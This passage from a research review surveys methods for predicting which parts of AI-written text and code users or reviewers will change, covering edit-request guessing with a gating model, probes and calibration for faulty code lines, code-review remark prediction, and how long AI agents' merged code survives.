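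The conversations come from WildChat, a public collection of exchanges with ChatGPT models. After filtering, Kikuta had 12,298 edit requests, each from a different user, and kept the 1,136 from January to July 2025 for testing. Claude Haiku 5.5 split each real request into separate requirements and compared them with the guesses. A guess matches only if it includes every requirement, though it may include others. A human checker agreed with 93 of the 100 verdicts they checked.

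The main score, pass@5, is the share of cases in which at least one of the five guesses matches. Kikuta also reports it separately for requests that contain information found nowhere in the conversation:

| Predictor | First guess matches | pass@5 | pass@5, no new information | pass@5, new information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4% | 10% | 13% | 1% |
| The same five popular requests every time | 6% | 17% | 20% | 9% |
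| Qwen3.5-9B | 10% | 18% | 22% | 6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 14% | 26% | 33% | 8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 13% | 26% | 32% | 7% |
| gpt-6-luna | 24% | 39% | 47% | 14% |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 28% | 47% | 57% | 18% |

A fixed list of edit requests, including "make it shorter" and "translate it into Chinese", predicts users' edits better than Llama does, even though it is the same for every draft. The list is a baseline, like the base rate in weather forecasting, and a model has to beat it before we can claim that the model understands the user.

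Requests with new information lead to ungrounded edits. In one case, the chatbot had polished an e-mail asking for a training session, and the user wanted to add that the team's regular Monday meeting could host it. The conversation hadn't mentioned the meeting. The averages imply that about a quarter of the requests contained new information like this. Long and complicated requests were also difficult to match. gpt-6.1-sol matched 66% of requests with one requirement but only 13% of those with three or more. Every model failed to match the same 39% of requests, and Kikuta leaves open how many of these anyone could have predicted.

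Every conversation in the benchmark ends with an edit request, and the instructions tell the model to expect one. The scores therefore measure how well models predict which change a user will ask for, but not whether they can recognise a draft the user will accept as it is.

### Deciding when to show a guess

Since most guesses are wrong for most models, Kikuta adds a gate, a second model that reads the conversation and the five guesses and estimates

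P(at least one guess matches | conversation, guesses)

The application shows the guesses only if this probability is above a chosen threshold. To train the gate, Kikuta fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on 40,711 sets of guesses from four models, with each set labelled by whether any guess in it had matched.

Kikuta then set the threshold so that 20% of the development cases passed. On the test set, this raised pass@5 among the guesses shown by 12 to 25 percentage points, depending on the model that made them. For gpt-6.1-sol, it rose from 47% to 62%, but users would see guesses only 28% as often. In 1,000 conversations, the numbers would be roughly:

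| | Sets shown | With a match | Without a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 1,000 | 470 | 530 |
| With the gate | 280 | 174 | 106 |

The gate removes four-fifths of the useless sets, but also almost two-thirds of the useful ones. Its area under the ROC curve averaged 0.69. The average was 0.68 for guesses from models that had not contributed to its training, so the gate had not simply learned patterns specific to the four models that had.

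When Kikuta trained the gate on the conversation alone, the figure fell to 0.58, so most of the information the gate uses must be in the guesses. The gate may largely have learned that short, common requests match more often than specific ones. If so, it would favour dull suggestions over perceptive ones.

The gate resembles self-knowledge in that its score rises and falls with success, so the application can use it to decide when to withhold a guess. But this ability comes from the gate, not from the model that made the guesses. When Kikuta had gpt-6-luna judge its own guesses without further training, the area under the curve was 0.51, no better than chance. The trained gate, built on a small open model, reached 0.66 on the same guesses. The gate's probabilities may still be too high or too low.

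The gate also estimates whether the user will ask for a predicted edit, not whether the draft is wrong. If a user misses the wrong hour in the e-mail from the first section and asks for a friendlier tone instead, the guess "change 3 pm to 4 pm" counts as a failure. A gate trained on many such cases would learn to hide that guess.

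## Calibrated probabilities that a line of code must change: the minimal-patch study

A user who overlooks an error leaves no edit to learn from. Gros and Devanbu replace the user with hidden tests, which always catch the errors they cover. They run the tests on each program a model writes, and if the program fails, they look for the smallest patch that makes it pass. Any line the patch touches counts as changed. They then compare four ways to estimate, without running tests, the probability that a line will have to change.

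### From a failing program to labelled lines

In one of the study's problems, a program must shift the digits of a number circularly to the right, but reverse them if the shift is greater than the number of digits. GPT-4o wrote `>=` instead of `>` for this condition, so shifting 12 by two places returns 21 instead of 12. Correcting the operator fixes the program, so one token and one line count as changed.

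The labels for all the programs come from the same procedure:

1. GPT-4o or Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, a small open model, writes one program for each of 1,775 problems.
2. Hidden tests check the programs. GPT-4o passes on 46% of the problems and Qwen on 34%.
3. Two stronger models, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, try to repair each failing program while changing as little as possible. Their prompts include the failing tests and, if there is one, a correct reference solution.
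4. Of the repairs that pass every test, the researchers keep the one with the fewest changed or inserted lines.
5. If no repair passes, they compare the program with the reference solution instead. If there is no reference solution, they drop the program.
6. A comparison program labels each token kept or changed. A line counts as kept only if all its tokens are.

This removes most edits made for taste, because the repairing models are told to leave working code alone. It also avoids missing errors that the tests cover. In the equation for edit likelihood, the catch rate is close to 1 for errors that make a test fail and 0 for the rest. The incomplete Base 7 repair from the Codex experiment would still count as correct, because the tests left out the case it got wrong.

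However, the labels now depend on which repair is used. Suppose the faulty line is `if shift >= len(s):`. Changing it to `if shift > len(s):` fixes it, and so does `if shift >= len(s) + 1:`. The first repair changes the comparison sign and the second changes the end of the line, so different parts of the line are labeled as changed. The line as a whole gets the same label either way, but with longer repairs, the choice could also affect which lines are labeled. Gros and Devanbu suspect that no program can determine in general whether a patch is minimal.

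The size of the patch also depends on who made it. These are the figures for GPT-4o:

| Dataset | Failing programs | Repaired by a model | Tokens changed | Compared with reference | Tokens changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ (short functions) | 25 | 22 | 16% | 2 | 47% |
| MBPP+ (short functions) | 83 | 54 | 18% | 26 | 71% |
| LiveCodeBench (contest problems) | 694 | 293 | 46% | 0 | – |
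| RepoCod (functions from GitHub projects) | 151 | 65 | 28% | 84 | 64% |

A reference solution may solve the problem in a completely different way, so comparing a program against it can mark harmless differences as errors. More than half of the RepoCod patches come from such comparisons, which brings back some of the noise that minimal patches are supposed to remove. The LiveCodeBench data has a different problem. It excludes 401 failing programs that had no successful repair, and these are probably the most badly broken ones.

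Some labels also depend on information that the model that wrote the code didn't have. If the request leaves a detail open and a hidden test requires a particular choice, the repair is an ungrounded edit.

Some evidence suggests that labels of this kind are good enough to use. In *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, Klassert (2026) made them for two newer models with a similar procedure, then checked 100 labelled samples by hand. The labels matched the location of the bug in nearly 90% of the samples, and most of the errors involved inserted code.

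An alternative is to plant bugs in correct programs, so the researcher knows exactly what is wrong. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, fitted correctness detectors to pairs of programs that differed only in a planted bug. On a benchmark of library-heavy tasks, the detectors separated those pairs accurately, but that accuracy didn't carry over to picking the correct program among programs written by language models. It therefore seems worth the extra work to repair real mistakes instead of planting bugs.

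### Four ways to estimate the probability

*Token probability* is the probability the model assigned to each token as it wrote the code. Gros and Devanbu score a line by the lowest token probability in it. This worked better than an average before rescaling and about the same afterwards. In *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) also found the minimum to be the best calibrated of five such scores, across 14 models that revised existing code. They used it to judge whole revisions rather than to find the faulty line.

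*Multisampling* samples five more programs from the model that wrote the original and counts how many of them keep each of the original's tokens. If three do, the token's estimated chance of being right is 60%, and a line's estimate is the average of its tokens' estimates. The method is related to R-U-SURE but simpler, since R-U-SURE searches for the most useful set of marks instead of counting. It needs no access to the model's internals, but it requires generating five extra programs.

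For a *verbal rating*, the model reads its own program and lists the probability that each line is "correct and unedited". This wording, taken from the prompt, combines whether a line is correct with whether it is left unedited, as the labels do. GPT-4o's replies averaged 432 tokens, including reasoning, and 96% contained a usable list. The researchers used the base rate for the rest.

A *probe* is a small classifier that reads a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while processing text. The model stays unchanged. GPT-4o's activations are not public, so Gros and Devanbu fed GPT-4o's finished programs to two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, one with 0.5 billion parameters and one with 7 billion.

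The probe takes the activations hₜ for each token t from a middle layer of the reading model, compresses them to 32 numbers, and combines the tokens of a line by keeping the highest value of each number:

uₜ = W hₜ

vⱼ = the highest uₜⱼ of any token t in the line, for j = 1 to 32

P(line is kept) = σ(w · v + b)

W, w and b are learned from the labels. Suppose one of the 32 numbers is high for suspicious comparisons, with a value of 0.9 for `>=` and 0.1 for each of the nine other tokens in the line. The line gets 0.9 regardless of its length, whereas an average would give 0.18, and less in a longer line.

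The same calculation accepts any set of tokens, so it works for one token or a whole program. Gros and Devanbu train the probe on tokens, lines and programs together, giving each level equal weight. In their tests, the method of combining tokens made little difference to skill, and the choice of reading model mattered more.

### Which estimator predicts the changed lines

Gros and Devanbu trained the probes on four-fifths of the data and tested them on the rest, rotating until every part had served as the test set. They fitted Platt scaling in the same way. These are the results for lines:

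| Estimator | GPT-4o, raw skill | GPT-4o, rescaled skill | GPT-4o, rescaled ECE | Qwen, raw skill | Qwen, rescaled skill | Qwen, rescaled ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | −0.34 | 0.03 | 0.01 | −1.18 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Multisampling | −0.13 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Verbal rating | −0.18 | 0.17 | 0.11 | −0.72 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Probe on the 0.5B model | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.02 |
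| Probe on the 7B model | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.02 |

"Skill" means the Brier skill score. Before rescaling, both models' token probabilities and verbal ratings do worse than predicting the base rate for every line. Rescaling improves the verbal ratings considerably, so their ranking of the lines was informative even though the ratings were poorly calibrated. The probes need little rescaling because they were trained on the labels.

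The probes did better on Qwen's code than on GPT-4o's. Gros and Devanbu think this is largely because Qwen makes more mistakes and perhaps more obvious ones. After rescaling, the other estimators did no better on Qwen's code. Multisampling scored 0.13 for both models, and token probability scored slightly lower for Qwen. Verbal rating scored 0.17 for GPT-4o but 0.10 for Qwen, possibly because a model that is worse at writing code is also worse at reviewing it.

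A skill score of 0.22 is hard to picture. If a predictor is perfectly calibrated and r is the base rate, its Brier score is r(1 − r) minus the variance of its probabilities, so

Brier skill score = variance of the stated probabilities / r(1 − r)

A calibrated predictor has skill only if it gives different probabilities to different lines. Suppose 30% of lines must change, about the share of GPT-4o's tokens that the patches changed. A predictor that sorts the lines into two equal groups would have a skill of 0.22 if the true rates in the groups were 9% and 51%, and a skill of 0.03 if they were 22% and 38%. The probe could help a reviewer decide where to look first, but many of the lines it rates as safer would still need changes.

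The formula also explains why token probability has a low ECE. If the scores carry almost no information, Platt scaling gives every line a probability close to the base rate. This is another case of bucket collapse, in which the ECE is almost zero, but so are the variance and the skill.

Ranking the methods by ECE would therefore put token probability first and verbal rating last, even though the ratings have more than five times the skill on GPT-4o's code. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar case with a newer model. GPT-5.2-Codex reviewed patches by an agent built on the same model and gave them an average 73% chance of success, but only 35% worked. Platt scaling reduced the ECE from 0.42 to 0.01, but the area under the ROC curve was 0.58, so the corrected probabilities barely separated working patches from failing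 ones.

### Finding the line or recognising the program

The pooled results include programs that pass every test, in which no line has to change. A predictor can therefore show skill by recognising which programs will fail, even if it cannot locate the error.

The published averages show how much this could matter. Roughly 65% of the tokens in GPT-4o's programs are in failing programs, and the patches changed about 45% of those. Imagine a forecaster who knows which programs fail and nothing else, and gives every token in them a probability of 45% and all other tokens 0%. The token-level skill score would be

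(0.35 × 0.45) / (1 − 0.65 × 0.45) ≈ 0.22

The best probe has a token-level score of 0.17 for GPT-4o. The probe has no list of failing programs, so the comparison doesn't prove that it fails to locate errors. But a method could score that high without locating any.

Later work suggests that probes do detect hard problems. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) trained probes to predict whether a whole program would pass its tests. For Qwen3-Coder, a probe given only the problem had an area under the ROC curve of 0.89, the same as one given the program. When they compared only programs written for the same problem, the problem-only probe fell to 0.51, about chance, and the probe given the program fell to 0.55. For gpt-oss-20b, the other model they tested, the program helped much more, raising the within-problem area from 0.52 to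 0.77. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) likewise predicted whether a smaller Qwen model would succeed, with an area of 0.88, before the model had written anything.

To test whether a probe can find the line, one has to give it only faulty programs. Klassert did this with probes on the writing models' own activations, and counted how often a changed line was among the one or three that the probe ranked as most suspicious:

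| | Qwen3-Coder, probe | Qwen3-Coder, random order | gpt-oss-20b, probe | gpt-oss-20b, random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top line had to change | 62% | 38% | 49% | 19% |
| At least one of the top three had to change | 81% | 59% | 71% | 38% |

The probes are clearly better than chance at finding a line that has to change. The 81% for Qwen3-Coder is less impressive than it looks, because the repairs changed 42% of the lines in its faulty programs, so a random guess would often be right. The repairs changed 17% of the lines in gpt-oss-20b's faulty programs, and there the probe more than doubles the chance of starting with a faulty line.

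When Klassert mixed in correct programs, the area under the ROC curve for lines was between 0.72 and 0.76, slightly below the 0.76 and 0.78 of the earlier probes on GPT-4o's code. Using the scores to decide which lines to flag was harder, with a best F1 score of 0.32 even when the cut-off was chosen to suit the test data. That favours using one predictor to select doubtful programs first, and then another to rank their lines.

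### What happens with unfamiliar code

A company that buys a probe will use it on code unlike the training data. To imitate this, Gros and Devanbu trained the probes on three of their datasets and tested them on the fourth. The rescaled skill scores for lines in GPT-4o's programs were:

| Estimator | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | LiveCodeBench | RepoCod |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
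| Multisampling | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| Verbal rating | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| Probe on the 0.5B model | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Probe on the 7B model | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

The probes scored 0.19 and 0.22 on the pooled data. On the new dataset neither scores above 0.08, even with the two Platt parameters fitted to some of its labels. The larger reading model also loses its advantage, perhaps because its richer activations made it easier to learn features specific to the training datasets.

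Part of the fall may come from how the score works. The patches changed about 2% of the tokens in HumanEval+ and 49% in RepoCod. In the pooled test, a predictor that only identified which dataset a program came from would have a token-level skill of about 0.06. Scoring each dataset against its own base rate removes that advantage.

The ranking changes on RepoCod, the most realistic of the four datasets. Multisampling does best there, with 0.19, while GPT-4o's verbal ratings drop to 0.03. The ratings do very well on HumanEval+, with 0.36, but that figure is based on only 24 faulty programs, and GPT-4o's training data may have included these well-known problems.

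Gros and Devanbu think multisampling works on RepoCod because the models learned from GitHub code, so their samples vary where they can't predict what belongs in a project. The way the labels were made may also have raised multisampling's score. If GPT-4o is very uncertain how to write a function, its samples will differ throughout. It will also often fail, and the comparison with the reference solution will then mark most of the program as changed. Multisampling would score well without having found a particular bug. A fairer test would use only the 65 programs that a model repaired.

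The difficulty persists in newer models. When Campos and colleagues trained a whole-program probe on one programming language and tested it on another, its area under the ROC curve fell from 0.88 to 0.79 for Qwen3-Coder and from 0.86 to 0.69 for gpt-oss-20b. They also asked each model whether the program was correct and measured the probability that it answered "Yes". This signal was weaker than the probe within a single language, but its area under the curve hardly fell when the language changed, and it then matched the probe for gpt-oss-20b.

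Gros and Devanbu also tested their probe on ordinary text. They trained it on GPT-4o's code, using the 0.5B reading model, and ran it on 1,200 answers from HaluBench, a collection of correct and fabricated answers to questions. The area under the ROC curve was 0.72, so some of what the probe learned from code carried over. But its probabilities were overconfident, and after they were rescaled on HaluBench itself, the skill score was only 0.07. The probe gave one probability for each answer, so the test doesn't show whether it could find the false sentence.

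A probe trained on text does much better. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) used human annotations of unsupported statements to train probes on four models that read answers from six other language models. The area was between 0.88 and 0.89. Simply asking the reading models whether an answer contained anything unsupported gave an area between 0.42 and 0.73. A model's activations can evidently hold information about errors that the model doesn't report when asked.

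Rathmayr and colleagues also found that calibration depends on which model wrote the text. Across all six models, 35% of the answers contained something unsupported. The best probe's probabilities fit that rate, and its F1 score was 0.76. For the two models that made such errors only about 10% of the time, F1 fell to about 0.40. A company that replaces its language model with a more accurate one would probably have to recalibrate its probe.

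### What an outside reader can and cannot show about self-knowledge

On the pooled data, a probe on a 0.5B model predicted the changes to GPT-4o's code with a skill of 0.19, compared with 0.03 for GPT-4o's own token probabilities. The small model could not have solved most of the problems and had no access to GPT-4o's internals. An edit model can therefore find likely edits from the text alone, so its success is not evidence that the model that wrote the text contained information about where its errors were.

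The result also doesn't show that GPT-4o lacked this knowledge, because token probability is only one possible signal of it. GPT-4o's verbal ratings scored 0.17, close to the small probe. The comparison also favours the probe, which was trained on thousands of labelled lines, while the ratings used labels only to fit the two Platt parameters. A probe on GPT-4o's own activations might have done better than either, but only OpenAI could test that.

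Qwen2.5-Coder 7B both wrote programs and served as a reading model, which allows a closer test of whether a model has an advantage on its own code. On the code it wrote, it reached 0.33 and the 0.5B model reached 0.31. It also led on GPT-4o's code, which neither model wrote, by 0.22 to 0.19. Its lead was no larger on its own code, so size alone could explain its advantage there.

The held-out datasets suggest something different:

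| Rescaled skill, dataset held out | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | LiveCodeBench | RepoCod |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B's code, read by the 0.5B model | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Qwen 7B's code, read by Qwen 7B itself | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.01 |

On average, the 7B model does better than the small one on code it wrote itself (0.12 versus 0.08) and worse on GPT-4o's code (0.03 versus 0.06). Its activations may therefore contain information about its own mistakes that carries over to new kinds of problems. The evidence for this is weak, because there are only four datasets and the results differ widely between them.

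Other studies mostly find that detectors perform only slightly worse without access to the internals of the model that wrote the text. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), a probe on one model performed about equally well whether its training text came from that model or another; the area under the ROC curve differed by at most 0.02. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, added a model's internal activations to a strong detector based on information from the model's output. This raised the area by 0.004 on open-ended questions and 0.039 on multiple choice.

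GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder both date from 2024, and newer models make fewer of the mistakes that a small model can spot. Labels are also harder to produce for newer models' code, because the model repairing a program has to succeed where the model that wrote it failed. Gros and Devanbu suggest that experts could repair the hardest programs by hand, since about a thousand examples were enough to train their probes.

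## Code review: predicting what reviewers will question, rewrite or delete

Minimal patches give clean labels, but only for programs with good tests. Code review is a more common source. A second programmer often reads a change before it joins a project's shared code. On GitHub, the author opens a pull request to propose merging a set of changes. Reviewers comment on particular lines, the author revises the code, and someone merges it. After that, anyone on the project can rewrite or delete it.

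Writing and review produce different kinds of label. An edit made while writing usually comes from the person who asked for the code and knows what it is for. A review comment comes from someone else and may lead to no change, because reviewers also ask questions and give praise. It can also be attached to the wrong place. *An Industrial Case Study on Shrinking Code Review Changesets through Remark Prediction* (Baum, Herbold and Schneider, 2018) gives the example of a misspelled method name, which a reviewer could point out anywhere the name appears. In *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025), whether a human wrote the comment was the best of 36 predictors of whether developers acted on it.

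Revisions before merging show where the code changed, but they include knock-on changes, such as edits to every line that uses a renamed method. Rewrites after the merge are the least like edits made while writing, since they may respond to a requirement that didn't exist when the code was written.

### Finding the parts that reviewers can skip

Baum and colleagues tried to predict which parts of a change reviewers could safely ignore. They studied 6,005 development tasks at a German software company between 2013 and 2018. Many of the reviews left no usable record of comments, so they used revisions as labels, counting every change made after a review began as a review remark.

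An algorithm traced each remark to the parts of the original change that could have prompted it. It first looked for an earlier change to the same line. If there wasn't one, it widened the search to the surrounding block, then the method, the class and the file. About 62% of the 704,000 parts had no link to any remark.

Baum and colleagues described each part with 52 features, including the author, the time of day, the age of the file, the number of lines, whether only whitespace had changed, and how surprising the new code was to a statistical model of the existing code. The result is a set of rules rather than a ranking, and a part that meets any rule is left out of the review. One rule excludes changes to whitespace, and another excludes files that have gone 78 commits (saved sets of changes) without a remark.

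On 311 later tasks, the rules skipped about 25% of the parts in a typical task and 23% of the changed lines of Java, while missing 12 of 1,940 remarks. Skipping pays off as long as

cost of missing a remark / cost of reading a part < parts skipped / remarks missed

Using averages that give less weight to very large tasks, Baum and colleagues put the right-hand side at 726.

That is a good result, but three simple rules account for 82% of the savings. They skip whitespace changes, changes to import statements, and binary files, which people could guess are mostly harmless without a record of past reviews. The rules based on less direct signs were riskier. For example, three mistakes in customer documentation would have been missed because the file was longer than 12,170 lines.

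The labels were also noisy. In a sample of 100 remarks from an early version of the data, 19 weren't real. Baum and colleagues warn of a feedback loop like the one with translation highlights. Nobody comments on code that a rule has hidden, so later data will seem to confirm the rule. Some of the company's developers opposed skipping on principle, and the team decided to display the predictions without hiding any code.

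### Pointing reviewers to particular lines

*Where Should I Look at?* (2022) takes the opposite approach and recommends lines that reviewers should read closely. Its system, RevSpot, makes separate predictions for lines that will receive a comment and lines that the author will revise. Heumüller and Ortmeier (2025), in *Previously on... Automating Code Review*, describe the method:

1. Count how often each word or symbol appears in the code, ignoring the order.
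2. Use these counts to predict whether a file will need attention, for instance with a random forest, which combines many decision trees.
3. For files that probably will, use a technique called LIME to find the lines that contributed most to the prediction.

LIME removes random sets of tokens from the file and measures how the prediction changes. *Predicting Defective Lines Using a Model-Agnostic Technique* (2020) uses LIME this way to look for bugs. In one example, the token `node` gets a score of 0.8 and `current` gets 0.1. The system flags every line that contains one of the 20 highest-scoring tokens, so it can also flag harmless lines.

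On three open-source projects, RevSpot had a top-10 accuracy of 81% for lines that reviewers commented on and 93% for lines that were revised. Top-10 accuracy usually means the share of cases in which at least one of the ten highest-ranked lines is right. This is easy to achieve when authors revise many lines. RevSpot reportedly improved on a simpler method by 56% and 15%. If these improvements are relative, the simpler method scored about 52% and 81%.

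Other figures for RevSpot are much less impressive. In the 2021 preprint *Where Should I Look at?*, it flagged a median of 50% of the lines that received comments and 42% of those that didn't, so it was only about 1.2 times as likely to flag a commented line as an uncommented one. For revised and unrevised lines, the figures were 45% and 40%.

A larger model didn't reliably predict where reviewers would comment. Heumüller and Ortmeier describe a 2021 study by Hellendoorn and colleagues, who trained a neural network on reviews from 245 GitHub projects. Reviewers had commented on about 10% of the code fragments. Even when the network picked only a few fragments, fewer than half of them had comments. Hellendoorn and colleagues concluded that the data were too ambiguous for a bigger network or longer training to help much.

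Part of the ambiguity comes from the order in which reviewers read files. Heumüller and Ortmeier cite evidence that the number of comments a file receives varies with its position in the alphabetical list, probably because reviewers tire. If so, whether reviewers catch a problem depends partly on the file's name. In *An Empirical Study on Code Review Activity Prediction* (2024), 29 professional developers left 23% more comments when the files most in need of attention came first. The researchers simulated the predictor, so this result is a best case, as in the Codex experiment.

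### Methods that reviewers delete from agents' code

AI coding agents can write a whole pull request from a short instruction, which leaves reviewers with more code to read. Much of the research on this code uses AIDev, a public dataset of 932,791 pull requests from five agents: OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Devin and Claude Code. AIDev attributes each pull request as a whole to an agent, rather than attributing individual lines. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) checked 325 of the merged pull requests and found that agents had made all the substantial changes in 67%, agents and people had both contributed in 22%, and people had made them all in 6%.

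Watanabe, Shirai and colleagues (2026), in *What to Cut?*, used a subset of AIDev to predict which methods (named blocks of code) would be deleted between the opening of a pull request and the merge. The subset had 12,343 new methods from 1,664 merged pull requests containing Python code. A tool tracked renamed or moved methods so that they didn't count as deletions. Only 2.6% of the methods were deleted, or 1.6% excluding those in files that were deleted entirely. In pull requests with at least one revision, the total was 9.9%.

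The predictor is a random forest with 23 features, such as the length of the method, the number of words in its name, the number of comments and the depth of nested loops and conditions. Deleted methods tended to have longer names and more code. The 23 features don't describe what the method does or whether the project already has a similar one.

| | Random guess | GPT-4o | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
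| Area under the ROC curve | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.87 |
| Share of deleted methods found | 47.5% | 2.6% | 82.5% |
| Share of flagged methods that reviewers deleted | 1.5% | 0.2% | 4.9% |

Deletions are so rare that most of the methods the random forest flags would be false alarms, despite its area under the curve of 0.87. Reviewers would delete about 16 of every 1,000 methods. The random forest would flag about 270, including 13 of those 16. A reviewer who postponed reading the flagged methods would put off a quarter of the code, nearly all of which the project needs.

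Three-quarters of the pull requests had no revisions, so none of their methods could disappear. As with the probes for faulty lines, part of the 0.87 may therefore come from recognising which pull requests get revised, especially if methods from the same pull request were in both the training and the test data.

One deleted method copied a list of records and added a region to each. GPT-4o predicted that developers would keep it, praising its clear names and the way it left the original records unchanged. Those are good reasons to call the method well written, but they don't show that the project needed it. Watanabe and colleagues point out that developers may delete good code because requirements change, the design changes, or the same function exists elsewhere.

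GPT-4o was judging other agents' work, so its failure isn't evidence about how well a model can judge its own. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) is more relevant because it tests how well agents find unneeded code in their own patches. Of the code they picked out, 65.7% was unneeded, but they found only 35.5% of all the unneeded code. Removing what they picked out also broke 1.8% of the working patches. The agents can evidently recognise some of their own unneeded code, but a reviewer couldn't rely on them to find most of it.

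### How long agents' code survives

Two 2026 studies follow code for longer and seem to disagree. Popescu, Gros and colleagues, in *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild*, collected about 110,000 pull requests and found that people rework agents' code more than human code. Rahman and colleagues found that people don't change agents' code any sooner than human code.

| | Popescu and colleagues | Rahman and colleagues |
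|---|---|---|
| Sample for survival | 1,560 commits for each of five agents and for humans | 648,959 lines from 2,794 pull requests |
| Start of the clock | The first commit with code, before review | The merge |
| Follow-up | 3 days, 1 week and 3 weeks | Until the end of 2025, at least five months |
| What has to survive | Every line added by the commit | The individual line |
| Human comparison | Code from a separate sample of projects | Code from the same project |

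In the first study, nearly half of the human commits were intact after three days, a higher share than for any agent. The differences were statistically significant but small.

Rahman and colleagues compared the rates at which people changed lines, using a model in which each project has its own pace:

rate of change for an agent's line = rate for a human line in the same project × hazard ratio

The model also adjusts for pull request size. The hazard ratio was 0.83, so agents' lines changed at a 17% lower rate than human lines. The ratio was 0.76 for Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code together, and 0.95 for Devin, which is indistinguishable from no difference.

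This advantage depends on giving every pull request equal weight. Rahman and colleagues explain the choice with an imaginary project that has 100 human pull requests. One adds 10,000 lines that someone reformats a week later, and the other 99 each add 10 lines that nobody touches. The reformatting changes 91% of the human lines but affects only 1% of the pull requests. When they gave every line equal weight, the hazard ratio rose to 0.91 and was no longer significant.

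The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Popescu and colleagues stopped after three weeks, and Rahman and colleagues also found no advantage for agents in the first two weeks (hazard ratio 1.01), with the gap appearing only later. The first study also measures survival from before review, so it counts revisions requested by reviewers against survival, while the second leaves them out.

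Requiring every line to survive puts large commits at a disadvantage. In the first study, the median pull request was 60 lines for humans and 376 for Claude Code, counting deleted lines. If each line had a 1% chance of changing, independently of the others, a 60-line commit would have a 55% chance of staying intact and a 376-line commit a 2% chance, even though their lines were equally durable. Real lines tend to change together, so the true effect is smaller. Size also can't explain every difference in survival, because Codex's commits survived intact less often than people's even though its pull requests were no larger.

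The choice of projects matters too. In the first study, three-quarters of Codex's pull requests were in projects with no GitHub stars, a sign of popularity, compared with 41% of human ones. Code in a new personal project may change quickly whoever writes it. Popescu and colleagues balanced their survival sample by popularity, but they didn't compare agents and people within the same project.

The two studies may not disagree about Claude Code. Popescu and colleagues found especially heavy reworking of its code, and Rahman and colleagues' estimate also points towards faster change, with a hazard ratio of 1.66, but it is based on 31 pull requests and is too imprecise to interpret. Rahman and colleagues list several of these differences in method as possible explanations but didn't test them.

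### Was the changed code wrong?

Popescu and colleagues leave the reasons for the changes to future work. Rahman and colleagues sorted them by searching the messages that developers attach to commits for words such as "fix", "refactor" and "upgrade":

| Reason for the change | Commits changing agents' code | Commits changing human code |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing a bug | 35.6% | 32.5% |
| Improving the code, adding features or documenting it | 38.3% | 35.4% |
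| Adapting to a changed environment, such as a new version of a library | 11.7% | 12.7% |
| Adding tests or security | 3.9% | 3.5% |
| Unclear | 10.6% | 15.9% |

Of the commits that changed agents' code, 54% had a stated purpose other than fixing a bug. If the stated purposes are accurate, a model that treats every later change as a sign of error would be wrong more often than right. The true share of changes that don't correct an error could be higher, because a bug fix often alters correct lines around the faulty one, or lower, because a developer may fix a bug without mentioning it.

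Keyword searches are also fragile. When Rahman and colleagues let keywords match parts of words, the share for tests and security in agents' code rose from 3.9% to 29.7%, because "auth", short for authentication, also matched the "Co-authored-by" line that agents add to their commits. They didn't check the categories by hand, and they warn against reading the share of bug fixes as a defect rate.

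Some of the other research they cite points to more errors in agents' code. Xia and Miller found that agents' code changed at about the same rate as human code but needed more bug fixes. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that 3.68% of agents' pull requests had a follow-up pull request to fix something within 30 days, compared with 2.34% of human ones. Code from agents and humans can therefore survive at similar rates even when the agents' code has more errors.

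The opposite mistake is to treat unchanged code as correct. For code that has already been merged, the equation for edit likelihood needs another factor:

P(changed) = P(someone works on it) × [P(wrong) × catch rate + P(not wrong) × preference-edit rate]

Both rates now apply only to code that someone works on, and the preference-edit rate includes changes for new requirements. With made-up figures:

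| | Someone works on it | P(wrong) | Catch rate | Preference-edit rate | P(changed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line in a busy file | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Line in a quiet file | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.04 |

The line in the less active file is four times as likely to be wrong as the other line, but people are only about one-eighth as likely to change it.

Rahman and colleagues' attempt to predict later changes suggests that a file's recent activity matters a good deal in practice. A model given only a file's size and its number of changes in the previous three months had an area under the ROC curve of 0.78, compared with 0.70 for one that used the words in the code. They then scored individual lines by the influence of their tokens, much as RevSpot does, and tested the scores on unfamiliar projects. Sorting the lines by length would have worked slightly better than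 using these scores. People later changed 36.7% of the highest-scoring tenth of lines in each file, compared with 39.7% of the longest tenth and 30.1% of lines picked at random.

Even a recent review is weak evidence that someone read the code closely. Only 21% of the human pull requests in Popescu and colleagues' data received a comment from a user. Half of the merged Codex pull requests were merged within about half a minute of being opened, although developers may already have checked the code in Codex's own interface.

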